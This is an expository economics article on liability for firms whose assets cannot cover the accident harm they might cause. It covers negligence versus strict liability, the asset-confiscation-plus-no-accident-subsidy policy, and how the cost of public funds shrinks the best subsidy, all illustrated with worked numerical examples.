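# Optimal liability and subsidies for accidents when firms' assets cannot cover the harm they cause

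## Why liability falls short when a firm can lose only what it owns

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for harm for which it is legally liable, though lawyers sometimes keep the term for defendants who own nothing. A large company is judgment-proof in the economists' sense if its plant could do more damage than the company is worth. Because such a firm can lose only what it owns, the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent accidents. Remedies that economists have proposed include making lenders or owners cover the shortfall, requiring insurance, and paying firms a public subsidy when they operate without an accident.

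Fires, oil spills, contaminated food, and drugs with unforeseen side effects can cost more than the responsible business is worth. Shareholders ordinarily don't have to cover the difference, because corporate law limits their losses to what they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that limited liability has been the prevailing rule for more than a century. They add that most commentators accept that it encourages excessive risk-taking but consider this a necessary trade-off for raising capital efficiently.

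### Liability when the firm can pay

Care is anything a firm spends or does to make an accident less likely. At some point, another precaution costs more than the harm it prevents, so the usual goal in the economics of accidents is to minimize the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability).

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example of an accident that would do harm of 100. Its probability is 15 per cent with no care, 10 per cent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 per cent with high care, which costs 6. The cost of care plus expected harm is 15, 13 and 14 respectively, so moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent a few more accidents.

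Two legal rules can lead a firm to that choice. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it faces the totals of 15, 13 and 14 and chooses moderate care because that costs it the least. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its care fell below a required standard. If courts set the standard at moderate care, a firm that meets it spends 3 and owes nothing, while a firm that takes no care expects to pay 15. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that negligence is the more common rule and that the law mostly reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

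A court applying strict liability needs only to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken. Outsiders often cannot observe care, which creates moral hazard, in which a firm takes too little care because others bear part of the loss and cannot see how careful it is. A strictly liable firm that can pay for all the harm it causes does not present this problem, because it bears the whole loss. A judgment-proof firm does, because its victims bear whatever it cannot pay, in effect insuring it without collecting a premium.

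### What changes when assets run out

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) added limited assets to this framework. A firm chooses care x, measured by its cost. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less. An accident causes harm l, which exceeds the firm's assets y.

Society does best when x + p(x)l is as small as possible. At that point the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar:

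−p′(x) · l = 1

The level of care that satisfies this condition, written x*, is the efficient level, and economists call the outcome with efficient care the first best. A strictly liable firm, however, pays only y when an accident happens. If it cares only about average outcomes, it minimises x + p(x)y and stops where

−p′(x) · y = 1

Since y is smaller than l, the firm stops adding care sooner. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 just as he would a liability of $30,000. The firm's care depends on its stake, the difference between what it has if no accident happens and what it has if one does. Here the stake is y. Shavell proves that a firm with very low assets takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

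An example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose a firm that takes no care has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and every $693 it spends on care halves that chance, so p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/1,000). With the negligence standard set at the efficient level, the two conditions give the following results.

| Firm's assets | Care and accident risk under strict liability | Care and accident risk under negligence |
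|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2,303; 1% | $2,303; 1% |
| $50,000 | $1,609; 2% | $2,303; 1% |
| $30,000 | $1,099; 3.3% | $1,099; 3.3% |
| $10,000 | $0; 10% | $0; 10% |

With this curve, the risk under strict liability is inversely proportional to assets, so a firm with half the assets poses twice the risk. The firm with $30,000 spends about $1,200 less on care than is efficient, which adds about $2,300 to expected harm.

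Courts cannot close this gap by awarding higher damages. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish firms that cannot pay from firms that escape being sued in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. If victims sue only half the injurers, doubling damages restores the right expected payment. But doubling a $100,000 judgment against a firm with $30,000 does nothing, because the firm still loses $30,000.

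The cap also weakens a firm's incentive to make accidents less severe, and the incentive is weakest for precautions that limit the largest disasters. Shavell's later book gives the example of a nuclear plant whose owner could add a second concrete shell around the reactor core, which would matter only in a catastrophe whose damage far exceeded the owner's net worth. If the owner has $100 million, a shell that cut the damage from $5 billion to $1 billion would save other people $4 billion, but the owner would lose $100 million either way.

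Shavell's model treats care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets intact, but money spent on safety equipment is gone when the victims sue. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, building on a 1990 paper by Beard, show that this makes care cheaper for the firm. In an accident the firm would have lost the money anyway, so each dollar of care effectively costs it 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. This discount can lead a firm to spend too much on care, but their equations imply that this happens only when the assets left after paying for care exceed a share 1 − p(x*) of the harm. If the efficient risk p(x*) is 1 per cent, those assets must exceed 99 per cent of the harm. For rare accidents that would do far more damage than the firm could pay for, the discount is tiny and Shavell's conclusion still holds.

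### Why negligence holds up better, and where it fails

The table shows the firm with $50,000 taking full care under negligence but not under strict liability. This is because an extra dollar of care under strict liability only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay, while under negligence the dollar that brings the firm up to the standard removes its liability altogether.

The firm can meet the standard, which costs $2,303 and leaves it owing nothing, or fall short. If it falls short, its best choice is the care it would take under strict liability, which costs $1,609 plus a 2 per cent chance of losing $50,000, for an expected total of $2,609. Meeting the standard is cheaper. For the firm with $30,000, falling short costs only $2,099, so it chooses to be negligent. Firms make this choice when their assets are below about $36,800, a little over a third of the harm. In Shavell's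 example with three levels of care, a negligence rule leads any firm with assets above 20 to take moderate care, while strict liability does so only above 60.

Summers had already analysed this advantage of negligence in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (*University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, 1983), for injurers who care only about average outcomes and cannot buy liability insurance. Shavell extended the result to injurers who dislike risk and added insurance to the model. He proved that the switching point is always below the full harm, so over some range of assets negligence produces efficient care and strict liability does not.

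Below the switching point, the negligence rule loses its advantage over strict liability. The firm is knowingly negligent, takes the same care as it would under strict liability, and accepts the risk of losing everything. In the numerical example, the accident risk jumps from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent as assets fall below $36,800. The negligence rule therefore fails for the firms with the fewest assets relative to the harm they could cause, where the judgment-proof problem is already worst.

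Even above the switching point, the result depends on how courts handle causation. In the standard model, a negligent firm pays for every accident it has. In practice, it can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. Suppose the firm with $50,000 spends $1,609 on care, which leaves a 2 per cent risk of an accident. Proper care would still have left a 1 per cent risk, so the firm expects to pay for only half of its accidents. Its expected total cost falls from $2,609 to $2,109, and being negligent becomes cheaper than taking proper care. In this example, the negligence rule then does no better than strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that, with this defence, negligence can do better than strict liability, the same or worse, depending on whether care reduces the probability or the size of the harm and on whether it uses up the firm's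 assets.

### Too much risky activity

So far the firm has already been in business and has chosen only how carefully to run it. It also chooses its activity level, meaning whether to engage in a risky business and on what scale. Shavell (1980) first developed this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, and it matters here because limited assets distort both choices.

A firm should enter a risky business only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm. A judgment-proof firm under strict liability counts only the part of the harm that it will pay for. With $30,000 in assets, it expects the risk to cost it $2,099, with $1,099 going to care and $1,000 to expected payments. The true cost, given the care it takes, is about $4,430. The firm will go ahead with any project worth more than $2,099 to it, even though one worth $3,000 leaves society about $1,430 worse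 off. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its hundred million.

Negligence does more to encourage care, but it leaves too much of the activity in place, even when firms can pay for all the harm they cause. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it weighs its benefit against the cost of care alone. In the running example, care costs $2,303, while the true cost of the activity is $3,303. Shavell points out that direct safety regulation has the same weakness, because a firm that follows the regulations does not pay for the harm that remains. When an activity stays very dangerous even with every reasonable precaution, whether a firm enters the business may matter more than how carefully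 it operates.

### Compensating victims is a separate problem

When a judgment-proof firm causes an accident, its victims unjustly go unpaid. Shavell treats this as a separate problem from the firm's weakened incentive to take care, since what victims receive can change without affecting that incentive. A taxpayer-financed fund could compensate every victim in full while leaving the firm's stake, and so its care, unchanged. If the state instead seized all of the firm's assets after an accident and kept them, the victims would get nothing, but the firm would have the same reason to take care as if a court had given them the assets. Compensating victims can also conflict with encouraging care. If the law requires a firm to carry full liability insurance and the insurer cannot observe its care, the victims are paid in full but the firm has no financial reason to be careful.

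Shavell argues that incentives are the main justification for liability today. Victims can insure themselves, privately or through public programmes, and the legal system is an expensive way to get money to them. Several estimates put its administrative costs at a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. Shavell acknowledges that most lawyers and judges regard compensation as the main purpose of liability. His argument is weaker where victims lack insurance, and he accepts in his 1986 paper that people may fail to buy it because they misjudge the risk. In that case he suggests compulsory cover for victims or a public fund.

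The economic case for confiscating a firm's assets after an accident, or for paying it when none occurs, is that both strengthen the firm's incentive to prevent accidents by giving it more to lose. Whether victims are also compensated depends on what the state does with the money it collects.

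## Confiscating assets after an accident and paying a subsidy without one

Strand (1992), in *Environmental Accidents Under Moral Hazard and Limited Firm Liability*, worked out how the state can best combine confiscation with a subsidy when firms could cause an environmental accident whose harm exceeds their total assets. The government cannot observe how much effort a firm makes to reduce the risk, so it can only treat the firm differently depending on whether an accident happens.

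Strand showed that the government can still achieve the first best if a dollar of profit counts for as much as a dollar of public revenue. To do so, it must confiscate all of the firm's assets after an accident and subsidize the firm heavily when it operates without one.

### How large the subsidy must be

Let D be the harm, A the firm's assets and S the subsidy the firm receives only if it operates without an accident. As before, x is care (here effort, not spending from the firm's assets) and p(x) is the probability of an accident.

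If no accident happens, the firm ends up with A + S. If one does, the state takes everything and the firm has nothing, so its stake is A + S. A firm that cares only about average outcomes chooses the level of care that makes its expected payoff as large as possible:

(1 − p(x)) · (A + S) − x

It keeps adding care until the last dollar raises the expected value of what it keeps by exactly one dollar:

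−p′(x) · (A + S) = 1

With the harm written as D, the earlier condition for efficient care is

−p′(x) · D = 1

The two conditions coincide when A + S equals D, which gives the size of the subsidy:

S = D − A

The firm loses its assets if it causes an accident and receives a subsidy if it doesn't. The subsidy equals the harm minus the firm's assets, so the difference between the two outcomes equals the full harm. In Shavell's example of an injurer who has $30,000 and faces a liability of $100,000, the subsidy would be $70,000.

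*The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) uses a similar condition in a model where a regulator sets one payment for an accident and another for safe operation. The firm's effort depends only on the gap between its payoffs in the two cases, so an extra $10 million paid whether or not an accident happens would not make it more careful.

To set the subsidy, the government has to know how much harm an accident would do and how much the firm owns. It doesn't need to know which precautions are available, what they cost or how well they work, all of which a court must judge when it sets a negligence standard. The firm usually knows these things best, and with a stake of D it has a financial reason to use that knowledge.

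### A worked example

Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, and a firm that operates safely has $100 million. Without care, the probability of an accident is 10 per cent. Reducing it from 0.10 to 0.10 − r costs 10,000r² million dollars, so reducing it to 9 per cent (r = 0.01) costs $1 million, to 8 per cent $4 million, and to 5 per cent $25 million.

Each percentage point removed from the risk reduces expected harm by $10 million. The first reductions cost much less than that, but the cost rises steadily, and once the risk is down to 5 per cent, any further reduction would cost more than it saved. But the firm can lose at most $100 million, so under liability alone each percentage point saves it only $1 million, and it stops after reducing the risk by half a percentage point.

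| Amounts in $ million | Liability alone | Confiscation and a subsidy of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's stake | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accident probability | 9.5% | 5% |
| Cost of care | 0.25 | 25 |
| Expected harm | 95 | 50 |
| Expected harm plus cost of care | 95.25 | 75 |

A negligence rule with the standard set at the efficient level would not make this firm take efficient care, because meeting the standard would cost it $25 million, while ignoring it costs $9.75 million on average, including its small spending on care and the 9.5 per cent chance of losing all its assets.

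The state pays the $900 million subsidy 95 per cent of the time, an average of $855 million. In the other 5 per cent of cases it collects the firm's $100 million, an average of $5 million. Its expected net outlay is therefore $850 million.

More generally, if p* is the accident probability with efficient care, the expected net outlay is

(1 − p*) · D − A

so each extra million that the firm owns saves the public a million. A firm with $500 million would need a subsidy of $500 million, at an expected net outlay of $450 million. With $950 million in assets, the firm would need a subsidy of only $50 million, and confiscations would cover its cost on average. The policy is most expensive for firms that own little compared with the harm they could do, which are also the firms that liability influences least.

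The larger stake also changes which investments the firm makes. Suppose new equipment would reduce the cost of every level of care by a fifth. The efficient accident probability would then fall to 3.75 per cent, and expected harm plus the cost of care would fall by $6.25 million. A firm with a stake of $1,000 million would gain about the same amount, so it would pay up to about that much for the equipment. Under liability alone, the equipment would be worth only about $62,500 to the firm.

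This helps explain why Strand also finds that the first best never includes subsidies for specific investments. In his model, investments can affect both the effort needed to prevent accidents and the effort needed to produce output. Once the firm stands to lose the right amount from an accident, it already has reason to make worthwhile investments, and a further subsidy would lead it to buy equipment that costs more than it saves.

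### Why the outlay is a transfer

Spending $850 million to reduce the total cost of accidents and care by $20.25 million is worthwhile under Strand's assumption of equal weights, because the firm's owners receive the $850 million and their gain offsets the public's loss dollar for dollar. The real costs are the $25 million of care and the harm from the accidents that still happen.

The following table compares the policy with liability alone. It combines taxpayers and victims, since money that the state confiscates could go to either.

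| Expected amounts in $ million | Liability alone | Confiscation and subsidy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, after the cost of care | 90.25 | 925 | +834.75 |
| Taxpayers and victims | −85.50 | −900 | −814.50 |
| Total | 4.75 | 25 | +20.25 |

Nearly all the money moves from one group to the other, and what remains is the gain from better care.

Economists call the firm's windfall a limited-liability rent, meaning the surplus that the state must leave a firm to make it take care, because the state cannot fine it more than it owns. Hiriart and Martimort calculate this rent for a firm with no assets. If e is the probability that no accident happens and ψ(e) is the cost of achieving it, the rent is

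R(e) = e · ψ′(e) − ψ(e)

Here ψ′(e) is the cost of a small further increase in safety, which at the efficient level equals the harm. In the example the rent is 0.95 × 1,000 − 25, or $925 million. A firm's own assets are part of what it stands to lose in an accident, so its net gain is the rent minus those assets. For the firm with $100 million, that is $825 million.

The government has to leave the firm this rent because it cannot observe how careful the firm is. If it had that information, it could order the firm to take the efficient level of care. Even if it reimbursed the full cost of that care, it would pay $25 million, which is $825 million less than its expected outlay under the subsidy.

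Giving profits and public revenue equal weight is a strong assumption, because it means the government is indifferent about moving more than $800 million from taxpayers to the shareholders of a dangerous business, as long as care improves. Strand found that if profits count for less than public revenue, the government should pay a smaller subsidy and accept less care. In the first-best case, however, the size of the subsidy is not a reason to reject it.

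### Why the state takes everything

Every dollar that the state lets the firm keep after an accident reduces the firm's stake in avoiding one, so the state has to add a dollar to the subsidy to restore that stake. If the state left the firm in the example with $40 million, it would have to raise the subsidy to $940 million, and its expected net outlay would rise from $850 million to $890 million.

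In the simple model above, a government that didn't mind paying a larger subsidy could let the firm keep some assets after an accident and raise the subsidy by the same amount, and the firm would be just as careful. Confiscating all the firm's assets keeps the subsidy down to D − A, the smallest amount that produces efficient care. If the state left the firm $40 million without raising the subsidy, the firm's stake in avoiding an accident would fall to $960 million and it would take less care.

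Because the subsidy rises as a firm's visible assets fall, firms have a reason to look poor. If the firm moves half of its $100 million to an affiliate that the state cannot reach, the state can confiscate only $50 million after an accident and pays a subsidy of $950 million without one. An accident still costs the firm $1,000 million in lost visible assets and forgone subsidy, so care remains efficient, but the public's expected net outlay rises by $50 million. The firm gains from hiding assets whether or not it has an accident, while under liability alone it would gain only if it had one. Hiriart and Martimort mention accounting manipulation and subsidiaries without cash as ways to hide wealth from a regulator.

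### Why an entry fee recovers nothing

The policy makes the firm much richer, but the state cannot recover any of the money by charging for permission to operate if the firm pays the fee from its own assets.

A fee of F leaves the firm with A − F, which is all the state can confiscate after an accident. The stake becomes A − F + S, so the state must raise the subsidy by F to bring it back to D.

| Entry fee ($ million) | Assets left to confiscate | Subsidy needed | Expected net public outlay |
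|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 850 |
| 50 | 50 | 950 | 850 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 850 |

With a fee of $50 million, for instance, the state collects $50 million at the start and expects to collect another $2.5 million from confiscation and pay out $902.5 million in subsidies. The public gains no more from taking the money early than it would have gained from the larger stake if the money had stayed in the firm.

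If the state charged the fee and left the subsidy at $900 million, it would save money, but the stake would shrink to $950 million and the accident probability would rise from 5 per cent to 5.25 per cent. The saving would come from accepting less care, and the state could save the same amount without a fee by cutting the subsidy.

A fee would work better if it came from outside the firm, for example from the owners' personal wealth that no court could have reached. The firm would still have $100 million to lose, the subsidy could stay at $900 million, and the state would keep the whole fee.

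### When care costs money

The example treats care as effort. When care costs money, the discount that Beard described, on money the firm would have lost in an accident anyway, slightly reduces the public subsidy that the firm needs. If the firm pays for care from its assets, an accident leaves A − x for the state to confiscate, and the firm's expected payoff is (1 − p(x)) · (A + S − x). It chooses the efficient level of care, x*, when

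S = (1 − p*) · D − A + x*

In the example, this reduces the subsidy from $900 million to $875 million. If the state paid the full $900 million, the firm would be slightly too careful, with an accident probability of about 4.9 per cent. Hiriart and Martimort likewise conclude that treating care as a monetary cost changes the formulas in their model but leads to similar insights.

### Bonuses for oil platforms

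Governments could use the same approach to prevent wrecks of offshore oil platforms. They could charge the operator a penalty after a wreck, or pay it a bonus for each period without one. An operator already has some reason to be careful, because a wreck would destroy its equipment and interrupt its production. The penalty or bonus has to account for the losses to everyone else.

Those losses can change over the life of a platform. Suppose that early on a wreck would cost other people $400 million, including the government's share of revenue from the oil still in the ground. Years later, with most of the oil gone, the figure might be $150 million. A penalty fixed at $400 million would be right at first but too high later, and one fixed at $150 million would be too low at first. The penalty, or a bonus that replaces it, therefore has to fall over time.

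An operator that can afford the penalty responds to it the same way it would to a bonus of the same size, but the penalty raises money while the bonus costs money. If the operator could pay only $100 million, the early penalty of $400 million would have only a quarter of its intended effect. Taking the operator's $100 million after a wreck and paying it a $300 million bonus if there is no wreck would restore the full incentive.

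### Accidents of different sizes

In the models so far, an accident does a fixed amount of harm. Sproul and Zilberman (2011), in *Accidents Happen*, let the amount vary. Firms in their model can spend money to prevent accidents, make them less severe, and contain the damage afterwards. The government observes only how much damage occurred and who caused it.

Sproul and Zilberman propose a subsidy in which the government pays each firm a fixed threshold, D₀, minus the damage the firm has done. A firm that does no damage receives D₀, while a firm whose damage exceeds D₀ pays the difference. Every extra dollar of damage costs the firm a dollar, just as under strict liability, and they prove that firms then choose efficient prevention and clean-up. If a firm might be unable to pay, the government can raise D₀ until the firm always can.

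When only one size of accident is possible, this is the same as Strand's policy. For the firm in the example, the threshold would be $900 million. The firm receives $900 million if there is no accident. If there is one, it owes $1,000 million minus $900 million, or $100 million, which is all it owns. The two policies differ for smaller accidents.

| Damage ($ million) | Payment under a threshold of 900 | What the firm ends up with |
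|---|---|---|
| None | Receives 900 | 1,000 |
| 300 | Receives 600 | 700 |
| 900 | Nothing | 100 |
| 1,000 | Pays 100 | 0 |

A government might find it hard to defend paying $600 million to a firm that has just done $300 million of damage. But if the state confiscated all of a firm's assets after any accident, a firm with a small leak would have no financial reason to stop it from becoming a large one. When accidents vary in size, total confiscation is therefore appropriate only for the worst ones. Limiting it to those accidents also gives firms a reason to take precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as a second concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, because they keep more money if the catastrophe is smaller.

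The threshold has to stay fixed. Sproul and Zilberman show that instead paying firms for the damage they avoid by cleaning up leads to too little prevention. A firm that cut a spill's damage from $800 million to $300 million would receive $500 million, while a firm that cut a smaller spill's damage from $300 million to $100 million would receive only $200 million. Both firms would have a reason to clean up, but the firm with the worse spill would receive more. The government would also have to estimate damage that never happened.

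Sproul and Zilberman point out that the government could instead pay the threshold in advance, in return for the firm accepting strict liability. In the example, the $900 million advance would bring the firm's assets to $1,000 million, enough to pay for the worst accident. Victims would be fully compensated if the damages went to them. The public would then spend $900 million, compared with the expected $850 million when the state keeps the confiscated money, because an average of $50 million would go to victims. The firm would have to keep the advance where a court could reach it, because it would be judgment-proof again if shareholders took the money as a dividend.

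Sproul and Zilberman's subsidy is also meant for cases where firms can refuse to take part, but persuading them takes only a small part of the $900 million in the example. For a firm with plenty of money that currently faces no liability, accepting strict liability would cost $75 million on average, with $25 million for care and $50 million in expected damages. A payment of $75 million would therefore be enough to win its agreement. This is within the range they derive, between the expected harm with efficient care ($50 million) and the expected harm with the care that an unregulated firm would take ($100 million). The firm with $100 million needs twelve times as much because it must be able to lose $1,000 million.

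Sproul and Zilberman warn that the subsidy may strain public budgets, because firms must receive it in every period without an accident, and that it can attract firms whose operations do more harm than good.

### When the law forbids rewards

A government may also lack the power to pay firms for avoiding accidents. Hiriart and Martimort note that environmental agencies in the United States can impose fines but do not always have the authority to pay rewards. Without the subsidy, the firm in the example would again have $100 million at stake and an accident probability of 9.5 per cent.

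Some rewards do not require a public payment. Hiriart and Martimort point to a better reputation with customers and investors, and to the permits, lighter taxes and less frequent audits that a firm may lose after an accident. These benefits add to the firm's stake. If an accident would shift $200 million of the example firm's profits to its competitors, the subsidy could fall from $900 million to $700 million. The subsidy would fall by less if the lost business also hurt customers, because the firm's stake would have to match that harm too.

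## Why the best affordable subsidy is smaller

Strand's first-best policy gives the firm in the example an expected gain of more than $800 million to cut the total cost of accidents and care by about $20 million. That is worthwhile only if it doesn't matter who has the money. Strand also showed that if a dollar of profit counts for even slightly less than a dollar of public revenue, the government should pay less than D − A and accept less care than is efficient. Economists call this outcome second best because it is the best attainable when the payments that induce care are a cost to society.

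A government might value a dollar of profit less than a dollar of taxpayers' money for two reasons. Taxes discourage people from working, saving and trading, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. The extra loss per dollar is called the cost of public funds, λ. If λ is 0.02, a dollar of public spending costs society $1.02. A government may also prefer leaving money with taxpayers to giving it to the shareholders of a dangerous business.

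Both reasons lead to the same mathematics. Hiriart and Martimort use λ in their work on extended liability, which makes a firm's business partners pay what the firm cannot. Their earlier paper, *Environmental Risk Regulation and Liability under Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (2004), instead counts each dollar of private gain as α dollars, where α is less than one. The two methods give the same results when α = 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 0.02 has the same effect as counting each dollar of private gain as about 98 cents.

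### What a little more care costs the public

With e again for the probability that no accident happens and ψ(e) for the cost of achieving it, the first-best condition is

D = ψ′(e)

The cost of public funds changes this condition only when the regulator can't observe the firm's care and the firm's assets can't cover the harm. The state must then give the firm a stake of ψ′(e) and leave it the limited-liability rent, R(e) = e · ψ′(e) − ψ(e). If the regulator could observe care, it could order the efficient level. If the firm could pay for all the harm, the state could make it liable for D without leaving it any surplus.

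To make the firm slightly safer, the state has to raise the stake by ψ″(e), the rate at which the marginal cost of care rises. The state pays this increase whenever no accident happens, which has probability e, so the firm's expected rent grows by e · ψ″(e). When accidents are rare, e is close to one and the state pays the increase almost every time. Suppose 100 firms like the one in the example all take efficient care. About 95 of them avoid an accident and collect the subsidy, but about 90 would have avoided one without taking any care. The state cannot tell which firms avoided an accident because of the policy, so it has to pay all 95.

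In Hiriart and Martimort's model, each dollar of harm or care costs society 1 + λ, because the public ends up paying for both. Each dollar of rent costs society λ, because taxpayers lose 1 + λ while the firm gains 1. For a firm with no assets, the government therefore minimises

(1 + λ) · [(1 − e) · D + ψ(e)] + λ · R(e)

and the best level of safety satisfies

D = ψ′(e) + [λ/(1 + λ)] · e · ψ″(e)

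The last term is the extra rent, weighted by what it costs society. Because it is positive, the firm's stake, ψ′(e), has to be smaller than the harm. A firm's own assets reduce the rent by a fixed amount, which ordinarily leaves this condition unchanged. Subtracting them from the stake gives the subsidy:

S = D − A − [λ/(1 + λ)] · e · ψ″(e)

When λ is zero, this is the first-best subsidy of D − A.

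### How quickly the subsidy shrinks

In the example, care costs 10,000r² million dollars, so ψ″ is constant at 20,000. For the firm with $100 million, the formula gives the following policies.

| λ | Best subsidy ($ million) | Accident probability | Expected harm plus cost of care ($ million) | Expected net public outlay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 5% | 75 | 850 |
| 0.01 | 714 | 5.9% | 75.9 | 665 |
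| 0.02 | 535 | 6.8% | 78.3 | 491 |
| 0.03 | 362 | 7.7% | 82.2 | 327 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 9.3% | 93.6 | 24 |
| Above about 0.052 | 0 | 9.5% | 95.25 | −9.5 |

Even a λ of 0.01 makes the best subsidy about a fifth smaller than the first-best subsidy, because the last dollars of the first-best subsidy barely reduce expected harm plus the cost of care. Raising the subsidy from $899 million to $900 million reduces that total by only about $25, since the firm is already taking nearly the efficient amount of care. But the increase gives the firm about $950,000 more on average, which costs society about $19,000 if λ is 0.02. The first million dollars of subsidy reduces the total by about $45,000, more than the roughly $18,000 that the transfer costs society.

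At a λ of 0.02, paying the full $900 million is better than paying nothing by about $4 million, but paying $535 million is better than nothing by about $7.4 million. Once λ exceeds about 0.025, the full subsidy is worse than none. Above about 0.052, which means counting a dollar of profit as 95 cents, even the first million dollars of subsidy costs more than it achieves.

Within limits, the best stake doesn't depend on how much the firm owns. At a λ of 0.02 it is about $635 million whether the firm has $100 million or $300 million, and the richer firm needs a smaller subsidy, $335 million. Hiriart and Martimort point out that a firm with enough assets will take efficient care without earning any rent. In the example it would need $925 million, where the state's expected payments just cover the cost of care. If the firm has between about $581 million and $925 million, the best policy leaves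 it no rent but still induces less than efficient care.

### Estimates of the cost of public funds

The subsidy in the example disappears when λ reaches 0.052, and most published estimates of λ are far higher. *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* (Johansson and Kriström, 2025) reviews estimates of 1 + λ, the cost to society of raising one more unit of tax revenue. Campbell and Bond put this cost at 1.19 to 1.24 for Australia, so even their lowest figure implies a λ more than three times 0.052. Dixon and colleagues estimate a long-run cost of about 1.5 for a package of Finnish taxes. Beaud's estimates for France run from 0.95 to 2.16, and the highest are for income tax changes aimed at high earners. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* (Boyer and Porrini) cites an estimate of λ of about 0.3 for developed countries and more for developing ones.

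Some taxes do less damage. Johansson and Kriström explain that a tax on emissions can cost society less than it raises, because it also reduces pollution. In their numerical illustration, each unit of revenue costs society about 0.8 units. But a government that spends this revenue on the subsidy still gives up the benefit of using it to cut a more damaging tax.

Many governments leave λ out of their calculations. The appraisal manuals of the European Commission, the European Investment Bank, the British Treasury and the US Environmental Protection Agency all explicitly or implicitly set the cost of a unit of public money at one. The White House budget office, OMB, was an exception, with 1992 guidance that added 25 cents to the cost of each dollar of public spending. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023) rescinded that guidance, but HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*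 reports that a 2025 executive order voided the 2023 version.

Leaving λ out makes more sense when the budget is fixed. British departments, for example, pay for most proposals out of budgets that the government sets in advance. A no-accident subsidy would then displace other projects instead of raising taxes, but society would still lose whatever those projects would have achieved. If a department has to turn down projects worth $1.30 for every dollar they cost, its effective λ is 0.3.

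### Why rare accidents make the subsidy harder to justify

The threshold of 0.052 is low because the full subsidy would reduce the accident probability by only 4.5 percentage points, from 9.5 to 5 per cent, while the state would have a 90.5 per cent chance of having to pay even the smallest subsidy. With the cost curve in the example, dividing 4.5 by 90.5 gives the threshold value of λ/(1 + λ), about 0.05.

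Suppose accidents were ten times rarer, with a probability of 1 per cent without care and 0.5 per cent with efficient care, and halving the risk cost $2.5 million instead of $25 million. The most the policy could save would fall from $20.25 million to about $2 million. But the rent under the first-best policy would rise from $925 million to $992.5 million, because the firm would collect the subsidy more often. The threshold would fall to 0.0046, less than half a cent on the dollar.

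Boyer and Porrini reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which a firm chooses only between high and low care. Suppose a firm with no assets can either take no care and face a 10 per cent risk or spend $25 million on care and face a 5 per cent risk. High care raises its chance of collecting a bonus by only 5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $500 million. The firm collects it 95 per cent of the time, which leaves an expected rent of $450 million after the cost of care. High care saves society $25 million, so paying the bonus is better than tolerating the higher risk only if λ is below about 0.059.

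The shape of the cost curve also matters. In the example, the first reductions in risk are cheap, and the firm makes some of them without a subsidy. Suppose instead that each halving of the risk costs $6.93 million, as in the first numerical illustration scaled up to $1,000 million of harm. The firm with $100 million then takes no care without a subsidy, and its accident probability is 10 per cent. The full $900 million subsidy lowers that probability to 1 per cent.

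On this curve, a small subsidy greatly reduces risk, and some subsidy is worth paying even if λ is 0.3. The best one is about $92 million, roughly a tenth of the first-best amount, and it reduces the accident probability to 5.2 per cent. Paying the full $900 million would leave society about $176 million worse off than paying nothing. If accidents were ten times rarer and care ten times cheaper on this curve, the threshold would be 0.10, and again no subsidy would be worth paying at a λ of 0.3.

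The no-accident subsidy is therefore easiest to justify when giving firms slightly more to lose would make a fairly common accident much less likely. For rare catastrophes, it is justified only if precautions cost extremely little compared with the harm they prevent, because nearly all of the subsidy goes to firms that would have had no accident anyway.

### Grants for safety equipment

Strand found that the second-best policy generally includes subsidies for specific investments, although the first-best policy never does. The difference arises from who benefits when the firm becomes safer.

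With the equipment that reduces the cost of every level of care by a fifth, a firm under the first-best policy will reduce its accident probability from 5 to 3.75 per cent. This prevents $12.5 million of expected harm. But the state also pays the $900 million subsidy more often, which costs it $11.25 million, and confiscates the firm's assets less often, which costs another $1.25 million. The public gains nothing on balance, so it has no reason to pay for a grant.

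Now suppose λ is 0.02 and the state pays the second-best subsidy of $535 million. With the equipment, the firm reduces its accident probability from 6.8 to 6.0 per cent. Expected harm falls by about $7.9 million, while the state pays or forgoes about $5 million more. The public is about $2.9 million better off, and the firm gains about $2.5 million.

If the equipment cost $4 million, the firm would not buy it, even though the total benefit would be about $5.4 million. A grant of $1.5 million would make the purchase worthwhile for the firm, and the public would still be better off. In the second best, the firm stands to lose less than the harm an accident causes, so it undervalues anything that makes accidents less likely, and a grant partly corrects this.

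A grant can help only with precautions the government can observe. An inspector can confirm that a chemical plant has installed a second safety valve, but may not know whether the night crew checks it. The government still needs the no-accident subsidy, or some other stake, to encourage care it cannot observe.

### When the firm's costs are hidden too

So far, the government has known how much money the firm has. In practice, a firm that produces cheaply may be able to claim that its costs are high and keep the difference. This also weakens its incentive to be careful, because after an accident the government can take only the profits it can see. If the firm in the example hid $20 million this way, it would still have that $20 million after the government took everything else.

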